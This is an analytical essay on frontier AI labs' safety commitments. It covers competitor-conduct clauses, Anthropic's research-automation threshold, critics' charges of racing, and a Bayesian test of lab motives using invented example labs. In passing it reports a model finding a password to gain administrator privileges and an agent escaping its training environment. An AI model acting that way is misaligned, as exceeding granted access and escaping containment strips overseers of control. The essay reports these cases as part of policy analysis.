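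Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* article, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a fair description, since Anthropic had met a threshold that has its own list of protections, but readers could take it to mean that Anthropic had used one of its provisions on competitors, which would be a different step.

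A company invokes a competitor-conduct clause only if it relies on the clause to proceed with weaker safeguards than its framework would otherwise require. The November 10 finding is about the pace of research. Anthropic does not say in the published wording that it will accept weaker safeguards because of a rival, so it has not invoked a clause by making this finding.

As of early December, there is also no public sign that Anthropic has used its special procedure for decisions that rest on marginal risk. Mowshowitz praised the August report for discussing both absolute and marginal risk, but the procedure applies only if Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Because the board and the trust approve risk reports, the first formal test after the finding will probably come with the next report.

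The two votes in that approval would be less independent than they appear, because the trust generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looked to him more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

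Competitors could still affect Anthropic's safeguards. In the position in the table's last row, Anthropic can continue without invoking any clause, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about whether competition influenced its decision.

### What Anthropic told investors it would do

Anthropic wrote on November 10 that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that it would publish further reports. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, it had promised to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. By early December, it had apparently not said publicly what meeting the threshold meant for its promises to delay.

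According to IT之家's translation of the November 2 version of the prospectus, Anthropic did not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models fully autonomously without effective human supervision and adequate understanding of the process, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to keep frontier model development under human control.

The translated passage contains no exception for a rival that removes people from the process. If Anthropic put that limit into its policy without adding an exception, the limit would be firmer than the promises to delay, which can stop applying when a competitor is close and careless. But "effective" supervision could mean that people choose each major experiment and understand its results, or that they approve hundreds of AI-written summaries a day. Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility" into some processes,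 to the point where people might find them difficult to understand and control.

There is already some evidence that models can exceed the access people mean to give them. 梁 reports that the November 10 prospectus included a case in which a model found a password and used it to get administrator privileges.

Anthropic also described strong pressure to automate. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but thought that most other measures for pacing development had to cover the whole industry. He wrote in October, before Anthropic voluntarily delayed some of its models, so that conclusion now needs some qualification.

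The statement about rivals resembles the reasoning behind a competitor-conduct clause, but Anthropic made it as a warning about its business. It did not claim that rivals' conduct would make a less protected model acceptably safe. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also not required to put shareholders first. It must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

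### The critics' response

The main public criticism came on November 18, shortly before the planned share sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) called the pursuit of AI that can build itself "breakneck". The same day, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center, a nonprofit, had joined a coalition behind *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

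The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that serves its interests, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have worked for competitors.

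The prospectus gives some support to the charge that Anthropic is racing, if Mowshowitz is right about the business plan. Anthropic's voluntary delays are evidence against the charge, though they have been short so far.

The claim that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges is correct about the weakening, since in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. "Quietly" is less fair to that change, because Anthropic announced and explained it. The word better fits the 2024 exception, which Anthropic left out of its list of the most notable changes. It also partly fits the November finding, which Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus, apparently without a separate announcement.

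Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying in its prospectus to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and was playing down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the charge that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors is less plausible, although it might rely on that reputation elsewhere.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly to the statement. McCandlish had defended the redactions earlier, in response to a narrower complaint. In his proposals for pacing the whole industry, Amodei indirectly addresses the charge of racing by arguing that the solution has to bind every developer.

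The statement's organizers accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They single out Anthropic because, in their view, it is the only one that presents itself as an AI safety company.

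## The case for safety-motivated labs and what it predicts at the threshold

Anthropic calls itself a safety company because of its argument for building frontier AI. Amodei summed up the conclusion in November, saying that by building AI carefully, Anthropic could lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This claim compares the world with Anthropic to the world without it, so it could be true or false whether or not Anthropic's own models are safe.

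Put together from the labs' own statements, the argument has five premises:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI even if a safety-minded company doesn't.
2. The risk depends on who builds it, and how.
3. A company at the frontier has influence that outsiders lack.
4. The company will use that influence for safety when it matters.
5. The benefits outweigh the harm of speeding up the race.

### Will others build it anyway?

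Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". He argued that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democratic countries stopped, and he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes the opposite view, that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. Karpf argues that technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation can change where that is. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz made the narrower objection that Amodei's January essay didn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later, in case the world needed it.

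The best reply is that one company quitting is different from everyone slowing down, and the argument only requires that a single company's exit would achieve little. Amodei has since changed his mind about a general slowdown, and by September he was writing that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities.

But "nearly as fast" could still mean a significant delay. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its rivals. If it quit and they kept to their own pace, the world would reach automated research six months later. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, so six months would probably be valuable. The further ahead a safety-motivated lab gets, the harder it is to argue that its participation doesn't affect the timing.

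### Does it matter who builds it?

In Amodei's view, whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

One difficulty is that every lab can think of itself as the careful one. If five labs join the race because each believes it is the safest, at least four are wrong. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, argues that the labs race mainly out of fear of each other, because each chief executive considers himself "the safe pair of hands".

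Another difficulty is that the labs' systems may fail for the same reasons, as Amodei himself warns in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. The more failures they share, the less it matters which lab builds the technology. But two companies using the same techniques can still differ in how closely they monitor their models and how readily they stop.

How much a careful builder can achieve also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing methods are largely enough, and little depends on what Anthropic does. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but enough work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control systems much more capable than people, so nobody should build them. Who builds the systems therefore matters most in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones,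 even a careful company would be wrong to go ahead.

### What does a place at the frontier add?

In 2023, Anthropic argued that safety research needs the largest models. Some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from the models themselves. OpenAI had made the broader claim in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

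Amodei adds that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the conclusion, and he gives no figures.

The research argument is weaker than it was in 2023, because outsiders such as METR can now study some frontier models without building any. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access much like an employee's. But someone still has to own the models and give evaluators access, and Anthropic committed to giving that access without waiting for its rivals.

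A company can also be at the frontier without being first. Amodei thinks a good example still has some effect, though less, if the company setting it isn't the leader.

### Will the lab use its influence for safety?

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only when the model was no longer as far ahead of publicly available AI. Amodei writes that the company has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead many times since.

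The usual objection is that labs abandon their original commitments over time. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years and removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit company (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a post that accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

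Labs also face the most pressure to drift when restraint matters most. Karpf notes that the company calling for a slower race is winning it, and is preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

In Anthropic's defense, giving an impression is different from publishing a commitment, and the company's position has not shifted in only one direction. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, but in September he asked for "even more prudence" than before.

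### Does the benefit outweigh the acceleration?

Anthropic recognized this trade-off early, writing that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on models far behind the frontier. To limit the harm, it generally didn't publish research that made models more capable. The trade-off remains, since Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

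Critics think the harm has been large. A forum commenter replying to Anthropic's 2023 statement, in *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up progress through a local race with each other. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise blames the split between the two companies for a race-like dynamic. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, another forum post, traces the acceleration to Amodei's work scaling up GPT models at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed.

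Amodei has a good reply about the early years. Models were too weak then to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so extra time would have helped little. Trying to solve alignment with those early models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That reply no longer works at the research automation threshold. Amodei now describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well, which makes each month more valuable than it was in 2023. So a lab that speeds up the race now does more harm than it would have then, and needs larger benefits to make up for it.

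### Five versions of the case

The labs have described several ways their participation could reduce risk. Each is an argument for having a safety-motivated lab, but the arguments predict different conduct once AI can automate research.

The replacement version of the case is "better us than them". In a description of itself written for Claude, quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. This version predicts that a safety-motivated lab will go ahead at the threshold, because a halt would leave the field to less careful developers.

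The argument also sets a low standard, since the lab only has to be safer than whoever would take its place. And it holds only if the lab displaces a careless rival, for instance by winning customers or researchers the rival would otherwise have had. If it doesn't, the lab adds another automated research program that could fail.

The version of the case that relies on setting an example is Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. Amodei distinguishes this from "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". A lab following this strategy should have safeguards that are visibly stronger than its rivals'. They have to be visible because rivals can't copy a practice they don't know about, and recruits can't choose a company for it. A lab whose safeguards were only slightly stronger than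 a careless rival's would not set much of an example.

One version of the case is that a careful developer can get ahead and use the time for safety. Amodei applied this argument to countries in January, when he said that restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still "comfortably" beating the autocracies. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead is based on similar reasoning about companies.

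Like that promise, this version predicts a delay that ends when the lead runs out, or earlier if the lab wants to keep a comfortable margin. The lab must first get ahead, so this version depends heavily on the premise that acceleration does less harm than good.

The influence version relies on the lab's credibility with governments and the public. It predicts that the lab will warn openly and press for rules, including ones that would burden the lab itself. Anthropic long concentrated on transparency laws, but in June Amodei called for binding regulation modeled on aviation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his proposal, outside testers would assess large models for four dangers, including automated research that could accelerate the others, and the government could block a model's deployment. His November proposals go further. OpenAI has also publicly asked for restraint, as Curi,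 Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

A lab can follow the influence version and keep building while it waits for the rules, but it can't hide the danger, because governments would then have less reason to act.

Finally, the conditional version justifies taking part only while safe development looks possible. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its role in a pessimistic scenario would be to provide evidence of the danger and sound the alarm. In a slightly less pessimistic scenario, its role could be to focus on safety research while halting AI progress. Amodei wrote in November that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

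That condition is narrow, because a lab could go for years without a good argument that its next model is safe and still never come to believe that safe development is impossible. Amodei named no test or outside judge for that belief.

The result could depend on what the lab assumes when the evidence is unclear, and evidence that AI systems helped to produce may well be unclear. In 2023, Anthropic's rule was to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that Amodei reversed this burden of proof in January by writing that much more significant action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The two statements aren't quite parallel, because Amodei was at least partly discussing when to write new rules, not when Anthropic should stop. But if Anthropic applied the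 January standard to itself, it could continue when the evidence was inconclusive, whereas the 2023 rule called for caution.

OpenAI adopted a conditional position of its own on November 30. Its leaders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved. They did not say where to set the first limit or who would check that labs respected it. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training environment.

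### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A lab that competes only to keep careless developers from winning has no reason to compete with a careful one. OpenAI accepted this consequence in its Charter, committing to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

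This promise is the reverse of section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, since it obliges OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

The promise would be hard to trigger even if OpenAI meant to keep it. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the rival would have to be ahead. Suppose OpenAI gave both itself and a careful rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival would pass the two-year test, but OpenAI could argue that the rival wouldn't get there first. The promise might fail in a close race, when it would do the most good.

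OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise, which was still in the Charter on its website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles without mentioning it. In the nearest passage, Altman predicts periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. OpenAI could cooperate in this way and still compete. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

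Altman did not write that the principles replaced the Charter, and he promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles changed. In its June policy agenda, however, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the ones that guide its work. OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also gives it a reason not to step aside, because it credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, and merging two leading projects would reduce that competition. The Charter's promise to step aside is probably still formally in force, but there is little reason to expect OpenAI to act on it.

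### What each version predicts

A lab can hold several versions of the case at once, and Anthropic or its chief executive has drawn on all five. The case as a whole is hard to test because at least one version fits almost anything a lab might do openly. Each version is more informative on its own. In the table, "relaxing" means lowering safeguards because of a rival.

| Version | Halting | Delaying while ahead | Relaxing openly | Relaxing quietly |
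|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Not expected, unless an equally careful developer would take over | Possible, if no careless rival could catch up | Fits, as long as the lab stays safer than whoever would replace it | Fits the logic, but outsiders can't tell whether the lab is still safer |
| Example | Possible for a short time, as a practice for rivals to copy | Fits well | Conflicts, because rivals may copy the relaxation | Conflicts strongly, because the lab's public example would be false |
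| Lead | Not expected once the lead has gone | Expected | Conflicts while the lab has time to spend, but not afterward | The same, though secrecy hides whether the lead has gone |
| Influence | Possible, as a warning | Possible, but not required | Fits only with a clear warning and pressure for rules | Conflicts strongly, because it hides the danger from governments |
| Conditional | Expected if safe development looks impossible | No prediction while safe development looks possible | Conflicts if safe development looks impossible; otherwise no prediction | The same, and it hides evidence about whether the condition still holds |

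## Would using a clause refute that case?

Suppose a safety-motivated lab reaches the research automation threshold, points to a careless rival and lowers its safeguards. Its critics will say they were right about it all along, and the lab will reply that it did what it had always said it would do. They may be arguing about different things, because a lab's defenders usually make three claims at once:

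- Its motive is safety, more than money or prestige.
- Its strategy works, so the total risk is lower because the lab takes part.
- It keeps its promises.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. A lab could care only about safety and still speed up the race so much that the world would have been better off without it. A lab run purely for profit could lower the total risk by inventing a monitoring method that its rivals adopt. OpenAI could satisfy every condition in section 4.3 and still misjudge how its weaker safeguards would affect the total risk.

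### The argument for refutation

A critic could argue as follows:

1. People put up with safety-motivated labs, although the labs sped up the race, because of how they would act at the decisive moment.
2. A lab that invokes a clause at that moment acts as any competitor would.
3. A lab that acts as any competitor would adds nothing to safety.
4. So the justification bought nothing.

The first premise is true of many supporters. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who feared AI catastrophe saw policies like Anthropic's as a compromise, in which a lab could go ahead for now because it would have to pause if it couldn't meet its own conditions.

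Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes different aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wanted to make companies work urgently on protections, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. On this account, much of the benefit comes before a model reaches the threshold. For example, Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist attempts to get help with certain weapons better than they would have without the policy. A commenter replied that about ten hours of effort could still get around any model's restrictions, though others in the thread disputed the evidence.

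The second premise depends on how the lab invokes the clause. Most competitors would weaken a burdensome safeguard if they could, but fewer would announce the change or keep their protections stronger than a rival's. Under a clause like OpenAI's, however, the lab may lower its protections to just above those of a very careless rival, and it would then differ little from most competitors.

The third premise leaves out the earlier harm as well as any earlier benefits. If a lab has spent years speeding up the race and then behaves like everyone else, its overall contribution could be negative. The argument therefore identifies a realistic way for the strategy to fail, but it doesn't show that every use of a clause refutes the case.

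### The argument for fit

The lab's defenders have an argument of their own:

1. The case always assumed that some rivals would be careless.
2. The labs published their clauses in advance, so a lab that invokes one is doing what it said it might do.
3. When rivals are careless, going ahead is safer than stopping.

The first premise is true, but it supports taking part in the race more than it supports relaxing safeguards. As the earlier worked example showed, going ahead with relaxed safeguards has to produce a much larger benefit to break even.

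The second premise is mostly true as well. In a 2023 post that Karnofsky quotes, METR introduced these policies and suggested such a clause. Under it, a developer might continue if it thought that others' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent this, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But METR attached the demanding condition that the developer should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was "no longer safe".

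OpenAI's clause requires the company to assess that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, which is almost the opposite of such an admission. So the labs did warn people, but on easier terms than METR had proposed. Publishing the clauses in advance is also weak evidence of motive, because a purely commercial lab would be just as glad to have published permission to relax its safeguards.

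The third premise is the most disputed. Karnofsky's main argument for it is that companies can enter a "grey zone", where they can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convince anyone that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky therefore expects a company that pauses alone to look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

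This is a good argument against pausing to raise the alarm, but a weaker one against pausing to finish safeguards, which work whether or not anyone else is convinced. Karnofsky was also writing in February 2026, before the heads of several leading labs called for a slower pace, so a pause might be better received now.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics have already accused Anthropic of breaking a promise by dropping its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy. The company dropped the commitment by rewriting the policy rather than invoking a clause.

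Karnofsky's defense is that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He also thought the old policy was doing harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. Goals that far out of reach had stopped motivating people. They also created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the thresholds, so that Anthropic could avoid a pause. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself.

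He also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its escape clause. He didn't think this would obviously have been wrong, but it would have left staff with two incompatible plans in the meantime. He expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient.

The critics complain largely about what Anthropic's employees had told them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure the models against state-backed hackers.

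Mowshowitz quotes a written example in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions at the time, not claiming that they would never change. A commenter compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

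People at Anthropic have conceded part of this. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though he had seen few specifics about who made which promises and who relied on them. Drake Thomas, another employee, went further, writing that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgment, including his own.

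Mowshowitz agrees with more of Anthropic's position than most critics do. He thought it was better for the company to abandon commitments it wouldn't keep than to pretend, and he thanked it for saying so in advance. But in his view, breaking a promise for a good reason still harms the people who relied on it and damages future trust. He also pointed out that the change goes well beyond the 2024 footnote, because Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold.

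On the text alone, Anthropic has a reasonable defense, since it had reserved the right to amend the policy and amended it openly. But a commitment to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome, and employees had cited this commitment to people deciding whether to trust the company. Thomas's concession makes it hard to deny that Anthropic broke at least the spirit of the promise. How much harm this did is less clear, because the critics gave few documented examples of decisions that depended on the promise.

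If a lab invokes a published clause and meets its conditions, it keeps its promise. The February episode is a reason to doubt that a lab will leave those conditions in place once they become burdensome.

### How much an act reveals about motive

Outsiders can't observe a lab's motive directly, but they can ask how likely an act would be under each explanation. Call a lab sincere if it mainly wants to reduce risk, and commercial if it mainly wants to win. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the lab is commercial, divided by its probability if the lab is sincere. Bayes' rule then gives:

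odds of "commercial" after the act = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or commercial, and that a sincere lab would relax its safeguards at the threshold with probability 0.6 and a commercial one with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. If the lab relaxes its safeguards, the probability that it is commercial rises from 50% to only 60%, because a sincere lab would often have done the same.

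How the lab uses the clause can reveal much more than the fact that it uses it. The table divides the same invented probabilities among four courses of action, so each column of probabilities adds up to 1.

| What the lab does | Probability if sincere | Probability if commercial | Conclusion from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% sincere |
| Relaxes openly, at a cost to itself, while pressing for rules | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% sincere |
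| Relaxes quietly while clearly ahead | 0.05 | 0.50 | 91% commercial |
| Relaxes in some other way | 0.15 | 0.30 | 67% commercial |

With these numbers, relaxing openly and at a sacrifice is as good a sign of sincerity as not relaxing at all. Other numbers would give other results, and the observer's initial confidence also matters. An observer who was 90% sure that the lab was sincere would still be 86% sure after learning only that it had relaxed, but would be 47% sure after learning that it had done so quietly while clearly ahead.

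### Details to watch

The size of the lead matters because a lab that is well ahead can finish its safeguards without being overtaken, so it can't credibly blame a rival for its haste. In a close race, both kinds of lab might use the clause to relax their safeguards, so an observer would learn little from seeing a lab do so.

Public acknowledgement is useful as evidence mainly when a lab doesn't give it. A commercial lab that expected an outcry would prefer to stay silent. But if Karnofsky is right that nobody would react, a commercial lab could acknowledge the change with almost no harm to itself.

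Sacrifices are harder to fake, if the lab really makes them and wouldn't have done so anyway. For example, it might give up revenue, hold back a product, or support a law that would restrict it more than its rivals.

Board approval is informative only if the board might have refused. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's board approved version 3.0 only "very recently", while Thomas recalled that staff had been discussing something like it since January 2025. A board that votes at the end of a year-long process may find it hard to refuse.

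Whether a lab drove the race matters more for judging its strategy than for judging its motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to better safety, and that this encourages others to join both races. If a lab's progress spurred its rivals on, the lab is partly responsible for the pressure they put on it.

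A lab that uses its clause without meeting the clause's conditions breaks its promise, whatever its motive. But if the conditions are easy to meet, meeting them may prove little. Karnofsky describes Anthropic's commitments about competitors as an attempt to signal intentions, not a robust solution to the coordination problem, and expects both their benefits and their drawbacks to be fairly small.

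These signs overlap, so an observer shouldn't multiply their six likelihood ratios as if the signs were independent. For instance, a lab that gives up a lot of revenue for safety will usually announce it, and the announcement then adds little to the evidence from the lost revenue.

### Can anyone test a case that allows both halting and proceeding?

A skeptic might object that the case for safety-motivated labs is untestable. If a lab halts, its defenders will praise its caution, and if it goes ahead, they will say it had to keep up with careless rivals.

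The case doesn't have to give every course of action the same probability as the commercial explanation does. If it did, the objection would succeed. In the table, a sincere lab might halt or proceed, but it would rarely relax in secret while well ahead, so doing that would be strong evidence against sincerity.

Defenders could respond to such an act by claiming that a sincere lab would often do that too, but this would make the best behavior weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose they raised the act's probability for a sincere lab from 0.05 to 0.5. The column has to add up to 1, so they would have to take 0.45 from other rows. If they took it equally from the two most favorable rows, each would fall from 0.4 to 0.175. Keeping the safeguards would then raise "sincere" to only 64%, instead of 80%.

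This works only if people set the probabilities before they know what the lab did. Labs could help by publishing their expectations. Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and he may adapt it for publication. If he published it before Anthropic faced such a decision, outsiders could compare it with what the company did. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the company is following an old principle or a new one.

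### Three invented labs

Alder has clear evidence that it leads its nearest rival by eight months. It needs three months to finish its safeguards for automated research, and it has promised to use any clear lead for safety. It goes ahead without the safeguards and tells nobody, but an employee later reveals this. The probability that Alder is commercial rises from 50% to 91%. Alder has also broken its promise and wasted the main benefit of getting a careful lab into the lead, since it could have finished the safeguards with five months to spare.

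Birch is level with two rivals, and outside evaluators confirm that one of them runs its automated research with almost no monitoring. Birch has a clause like OpenAI's. It stops requiring a person to review every experiment but keeps its other safeguards, which are still much better than the rival's. Its board approves the change, and Birch announces it. Birch also keeps its best model off the market until it can restore the reviews, and lobbies for limits that would apply to itself too. The probability that Birch is sincere rises to 80%. Birch has kept its promise if its experiments are safe enough not to meaningfully increase the overall risk. But if they added three percentage points to Birch's own risk, the overall risk could rise by nearly as much, and Birch would have failed its clause's main condition even if it was sincere.

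Cedar led the field for three years. Its rivals copied its methods for automating research and are now a month behind. Cedar relaxes its safeguards openly, with its board's approval, and meets its clause's conditions, but it makes no sacrifice and asks for no new rules. This fits the table's last row and is fairly weak evidence that Cedar is commercial, raising the probability to 67%. Cedar has kept its promise, but its strategy looks much worse, because its methods helped competitors catch up and it then cited them as its reason to relax. Even if Cedar were sincere, the world might have been safer without it.

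### Applying the test to Anthropic

Anthropic has announced that it met its threshold, but that doesn't amount to invoking a clause, so nobody can yet assess how it relaxes its commitments. Several of the same details are already visible, however.

There is no public proof of a clear lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

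Anthropic disclosed the finding, but quietly, and it gave METR broad access but redacted much of the evidence. The redactions reveal little about its motive, because a sincere lab might well want them, since leaked methods could speed up everyone else, and a commercial lab would want them too.

The best evidence of sincerity is that Anthropic has accepted some delays without waiting for its rivals to do the same. According to Lotz, it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It wanted to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay could use up half that lead. In September, Amodei had committed the company to only one unilateral step, embedded evaluators. By the end of November, it had added this delay, a 14-day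 wait before it uses new models to improve their successors, and a pause in releasing advanced models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much danger these steps would postpone. The pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. But if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

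These estimates count more against the strategy than against the motive, because a delay can cost a company a lot of business and still do little for safety. How much the delay reveals about Anthropic's motive depends on what it cost the company, which is hard to judge from outside. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut, which followed an offering that raised $81 billion. It was therefore not advertising its caution to investors in that offering, but the money it had raised also made the delay easier to afford.

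A commercial lab might have taken some of the same steps. Better security protects a valuable asset, and Lotz noted that calls for new restrictions were growing ahead of a coming change of power in Washington. A company that expects regulation has reason to volunteer for measures it finds acceptable.

As a rough illustration, suppose a sincere lab would have taken these steps with probability 0.6 and a commercial one with probability 0.3. From even odds, the probability that the lab is sincere rises to 67%. If a sincere lab would have disclosed the threshold finding as quietly as this one did with probability 0.4, and a commercial one with probability 0.6, it falls to 57%. This treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, which they may not be. A modest shift toward sincerity seems about right, and it wouldn't persuade anyone who started out confident that the lab was commercial.

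Mowshowitz set a stricter test in April, when he promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Delaying one training run by six weeks while other research continues probably doesn't meet that test. In December, he still described Anthropic as a company that sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

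Anthropic has probably not broken any of its current promises about competitors by continuing, since neither promise to delay clearly applied. In November it did more than its policy required, but those voluntary steps don't undo the February change, because people who relied on the old policy expected a commitment, and Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

The claim about strategy is the hardest of the three to judge, because it depends on how rivals respond and how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, Anthropic's example would not be enough even if every American rival copied it.
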